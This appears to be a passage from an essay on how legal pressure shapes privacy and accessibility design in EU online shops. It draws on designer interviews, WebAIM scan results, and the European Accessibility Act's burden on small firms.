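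European privacy law gives some idea of how designers behave once a requirement has been in force for years. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. For *Privacy Starts with UI* (2026), Maloku, Klymenko and colleagues interviewed 15 people who design, build or study user interfaces, nine of them in Germany, between January and March 2025.

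Several interviewees said that real change in their teams came only after a public scandal, a data breach or a regulator's fine. Some teams had invested in privacy after a regulatory audit, public criticism or an internal whistleblower. After a competitor's scandal or a change in an app store's rules, others added explanations of how they used data. App stores can enforce rules effectively because they can block an app immediately, while a court may take a year.

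These accounts suggest that outside pressure does change products, but that a law that seems distant may not be enough. The GDPR had applied to these teams all along, but they acted when they could see the danger, even if another company had got into trouble. A few well-publicised cases could therefore influence far more companies than a regulator has time to inspect, and this may be the main effect of the Carrefour ruling.

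Fear also had drawbacks. Some designers said they aimed to stay out of trouble, an attitude Maloku and colleagues found more often where the legal department controlled decisions. One designer "just waited around to hear back from legal". Others saw teams add privacy at the last minute by copying legal text into a pop-up. Years of legal duties had not removed the pressure to ship. Four interviewees had gone along with designs they were uncomfortable with because of deadlines, hierarchy or fear of slowing the team down.

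Maloku and colleagues conclude that designers care about privacy but lack support. One of their interviewees disagreed, saying of his many designer friends that "nobody cares". A small group of volunteers can't show which view is right. But if he is even partly right, the case for legal pressure is stronger, because a law does not depend on designers caring.

### Minimum compliance

The usual objection to relying on law is that companies will do only what it requires, and the interviews support this. Legal documents required designers to "give users control" but didn't show what that should look like on a screen, so designers defaulted to minimal compliance.

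A company can meet a privacy requirement with a cookie pop-up that makes its site harder for disabled people to use. In a comment on WebAIM's post about its 2026 results, a reader who builds tools for disabled people complains that some users need 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer to a button, and that almost every new site makes them do this before they can read anything.

However, minimal compliance helps users more in accessibility than in privacy. A consent box that nobody reads gives users almost nothing, while a labelled button lets a blind customer complete her order, even if the company added the label only because it feared a lawsuit. If Carrefour meets every criterion in the French standard and does nothing more for accessibility, many blind people will still be better off than they were when it met 71 per cent. They may still find the shop slow and irritating, since a site can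 meet every criterion even if nobody has watched a blind person use it.

### Small firms

Accessibility costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A hypothetical €15,000 bill for an audit and repairs would be 0.5 per cent of annual revenue for a shop that takes €3 million, but 0.005 per cent for one that takes €300 million. The exemption covers only the smallest service companies, and a firm with nine employees can lose it by hiring a tenth.

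The European Union argues that small companies also gain from common rules. Before the Act, a firm that wanted to sell in several countries might have had to meet different accessibility requirements in each, which, according to the preamble, discouraged small firms from expanding abroad. The Auchan ruling weakens this argument a little, because companies still have to find out how each country interprets the Act.

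Much of the burden also depends on other companies' software, because small shops rarely write their own websites. In the 2025 scan, home pages built with Shopify and WooCommerce, two popular systems for online shops, averaged 70 and 76 errors. WebAIM warns that figures like these do not prove that a system caused the errors. But if a fault is in a shared template, the supplier could repair it once for thousands of shops. Under the Act, the shopkeeper is responsible for the fault even when only the supplier can change the template, and the supplier often has no direct duty to do so.
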